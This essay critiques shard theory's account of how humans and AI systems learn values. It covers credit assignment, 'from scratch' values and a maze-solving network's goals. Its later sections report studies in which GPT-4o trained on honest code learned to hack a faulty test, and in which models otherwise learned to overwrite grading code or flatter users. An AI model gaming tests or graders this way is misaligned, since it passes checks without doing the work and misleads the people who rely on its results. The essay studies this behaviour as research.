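Predictive processing is the theory that the brain constantly predicts its own inputs and corrects itself when it is wrong. Jan Kulveit had combined this theory with a plural model of the mind in *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*. In a later exchange (*All of Jan Kulveit's Comments + Replies*), he explains that evolution inserts certain false predictions into the brain, and that these can look like agents. For example, a fixed prediction of not being hungry is false whenever the body needs food, and eating can make it true.

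Kulveit's parts therefore start out inborn, unlike shard theory's. In the same exchange, the AI researcher Abram Demski asked whether and how credit assignment would determine the voting power of such subagents. Demski pointed out that if credit went to whichever subagent was active when a reward arrived, short-sighted subagents would undercut those with long-term plans, much as short terms of office make long-term policy difficult. Kulveit replied that Demski seemed to have a different model in mind.

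Shard theory sets out to answer Demski's question, so it adds something to the older model. But its answer is incomplete. Pope and Turner say that credit goes to earlier thoughts as well as to the last one, but they don't say how far back it reaches or how it is divided. For example, a shard for saving money may have become inactive long before the savings pay for anything. Holland's bucket brigade at least specifies how the first rule in a chain receives credit.

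The theory's supporters don't always claim that much originality. In October 2022, CHAI introduced it as a theory that starts from predictive processing and reinforcement learning. Udell writes in the overview *Shard Theory* that it can be thought of as "simply applying the modern ML lens" to how people and machines learn values. On this reading, the objection that its component ideas are old is correct but not very serious.

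Other critics think the theory is empty. One complained that it only restates what many machine learning researchers assume by default, that a network is a set of heuristics, or rules of thumb. According to this critic, the interesting question is how simple rules combine into parts with real goals, as in Minsky's work, and shard theorists avoid it. Another critic said that the theory starts with rules such as "if a diamond is nearby, go to it" and ends with shards that negotiate with each other. To this critic, the theory seems to move the mystery of how one becomes the other inside the head without explaining it.

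Turner agreed that there was a substantial gap but denied that shard theory merely restates the default view. People who say "heuristics" usually mean a collection of shallow statistical tricks, while Turner meant heuristics that interlock to produce intelligence. The juice story describes the first few such links but stops well before negotiation. Turner admitted burning out before writing more than the introductory material, partly from frustration at being told that everyone already knew it.

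Roger makes the objection more technical. Programs such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, have one component that suggests moves and another that judges how good a position is. Shard theory seems to replace the judging component with a set of shards, and Roger doubts that this predicts anything different from saying that the judging component is a neural network. His doubt is justified as long as nobody can identify the shards. If researchers could, they could use the theory to predict which behaviours should change together when the rewards in one context change, which they couldn't do knowing only that the component is a neural network.

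### Values about things, learned from scratch

Pope and Turner's account of how a value comes to be about something in the world holds up best against these objections. Adams and Dickinson had already shown that a rat's behaviour can depend on an idea of the food it is working for, but they didn't need to explain how crude rewards and a growing world model could give a rat or a child such an idea to care about. The juice story offers an explanation, though the evidence for it is still indirect.

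The claim that people learn their values from scratch is more distinctive and easier to misunderstand. *Shard theory is it true for humans* quotes Pope and Turner rejecting "an incredibly complicated, genetically hard-coded set of drives". In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Pope explained that people have several cortices and that genes specify how each is structured at birth. This structure contains little information about behaviour, as do the starting values a programmer chooses for a network. Pope also accepted that genes specify a few circuits exactly. "From scratch" therefore means starting with very little built-in behaviour. This is easier to defend than a blank slate, but it leaves more room for argument about which few things are built in.

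This matters for AI because Pope wants to reproduce the process that gives people their values, not just the values researchers can list. In the same interview, he compares two ways of copying a painting. A camera records every visible detail more accurately than a second painter could, but misses the texture of the brushstrokes and the smell of the paint. If nobody knows which features matter, copying the painter's method is more likely to preserve the important ones. The host, Daniel Filan, objects that taking a good photograph is much easier than learning to paint well. Pope replies that the analogy fails there, because no method other than deep learning can yet produce an intelligent agent.

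To copy the process, developers would need to know how sensitive it is. Shard theorists expect values to depend heavily on the order of early experiences. Suppose a simple learner can pull one of two levers, the first worth 1 and the second worth 10, but initially estimates both at −1. If it always chooses the lever with the higher estimate and happens to try the first one, its estimate for that lever rises and it never tries the second. Shard theorists also hope to choose rewards that reliably lead to good values. That could still be possible if order matters, but it becomes harder the more the outcome depends on small accidents. Small networks trained on identical arithmetic problems have ended up with different internal solutions just because they started from different random numbers.

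Researchers can at least look for shards in trained networks. Turner and colleagues examined a network that steers a mouse through mazes to cheese, which was always near the top right corner during training. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner, as if the network had learned both goals. The researchers found parts of the network's internal activity that tracked the cheese, and they could redirect the mouse by changing them. Turner took this as evidence of several goals that depend on the situation. The experiment shows that a network can contain a usable representation of a goal, but a network with two goals is much simpler than a person, who cares about many things, such as friends and a career.

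### Good answers with bad reasoning

Experiments on language models can test whether training strengthens the thoughts that led to an answer, as the juice story requires, or only the answer itself. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* describes one such experiment from 2025. The models wrote code for problems with one wrong test. An honest solution ignores the wrong test, while a "hack" adds a special case just to pass it. The researchers told a model to hack and kept only the solutions in which it hadn't. They then trained models on these 146 honest solutions, including the written reasoning, with the instruction to hack removed.

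GPT-4o hacked more often after training, although every final answer in its training was honest. About half of the written reasoning mentioned the tests, and 32 per cent included a stated intention to pass them. Apparently the model learned to think about passing tests and sometimes acted on this. Hacking became less common in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which hacked a lot to begin with, but it was still more common than after training that left the instruction in place.

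This may be because an action that the model would probably have taken anyway changes the weights very little. In the formula for the toy policy, the change is proportional to 1 − *p*. If GPT-4o would normally give an honest answer with probability 0.9 but reason about passing tests with probability 0.1, training would strengthen the reasoning nine times as much as the honesty. Training on an honest answer has a larger effect on a model that usually hacks, so its hacking can fall. One commenter made a similar guess about the difference between the reasoning and the answers. Nobody had yet trained a model on the answers alone, which would be the obvious check.

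In the discussion under *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Turner called the result a win for the view that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. Oliver Daniels answered that alignment researchers had worried about systems earning reward for the wrong reasons long before 2022. Another commenter thought that the good parts of shard theory basically explain policy-gradient learning to the safety community, but that this explanation was needed and shard theory's authors deserve credit for it. The calculation above supports this commenter's view, since it uses only the standard update.

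Another commenter noted that the experiment trained the models on the text of the reasoning. Models trained to write about tests would be expected to write about them more. Shard theory is about the hidden computations that produce the words, and training may strengthen whichever computation produces those words most easily, which might not be the one that first produced them. The result therefore fits the juice story but does not confirm the part about a baby's unspoken thoughts.

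*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (2026) reverses the method. The researchers collected responses to prompts that discouraged misbehaviour, then trained models as if the prompts had permitted it. This kept the models from learning to special-case tests, overwrite the code that graded them, or flatter users, even when the training signal would have rewarded these behaviours. According to a longer account of the work, swapping the two kinds of prompt, as in the earlier experiment, strongly encouraged misbehaviour.

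Good behaviour learned under permissive prompts seems to have spread to other contexts, which wouldn't have happened if each learned disposition belonged strictly to the context that produced it. The same thing can happen in the toy policy. Suppose the model behaves well with probability 0.95 when told to, 0.2 when told it needn't, and 0.5 when told nothing, and that each kind of prompt overlaps by 0.4 with the case of no instruction. One rewarded example under the strict prompt raises the probability of good behaviour without instructions from 0.5 to only about 0.505, while the same example under the permissive prompt raises it to 0.58. These numbers are invented, and real models are far more complicated, but the example shows that what a model learns can depend on the prompt and still apply elsewhere.

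### What the juice story leaves out

Pope and Turner admit that their account doesn't yet cover imitation, culture, moral reflection or learned reinforcers. These are large omissions in a theory of human values. A toddler who holds a banana to her ear like a telephone has probably never been rewarded for doing so. Smiles may have rewarded her for copying in general, but what she copies would still depend on the adults around her, and no one could predict from a record of her rewards that she would pick up a banana.

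In the AXRP interview, Pope brought culture into his account of values to some extent. He described values partly as a tendency for certain plans to come to mind, and partly as preferences between plans. Asked how to get their mother out of a burning building, people think of firefighters rescuing her, not of an explosion that throws her body clear. Filan objected that plans also come to mind because they are easy or familiar, which has little to do with values. Pope answered that values differ from other such tendencies mainly in whether other people approve of them and whether the person endorses them on reflection. Most programmers wouldn't mind a pill that made them better at one programming language than another, but they would want to go on being good people.

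This is a sensible answer, and it makes stale popcorn less of a problem for the theory, since hardly anyone endorses eating it. But it also changes the theory, which in 2022 counted any contextual influence on decisions as a value, however it formed. If endorsement separates values from other habits, a theory of how values form has to explain endorsement, including cases where someone reads an argument about animals and gives up meat without ever having suffered for eating it. A shard theorist could say that the argument extended an old concern about cruelty to a new context. That may be how it works, but the juice story doesn't explain why the concern outweighs years of reward for eating meat, or why another reader of the same argument keeps eating it.

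Learned reinforcers complicate even simple cases. No inborn circuit responds to banknotes, yet money can strengthen behaviour. In the rat and lever example, a tray full of pellets came to strengthen pressing because the rat had learned what usually followed. If learned expectations can reinforce behaviour in people too, the values a child forms early influence which ones form later.
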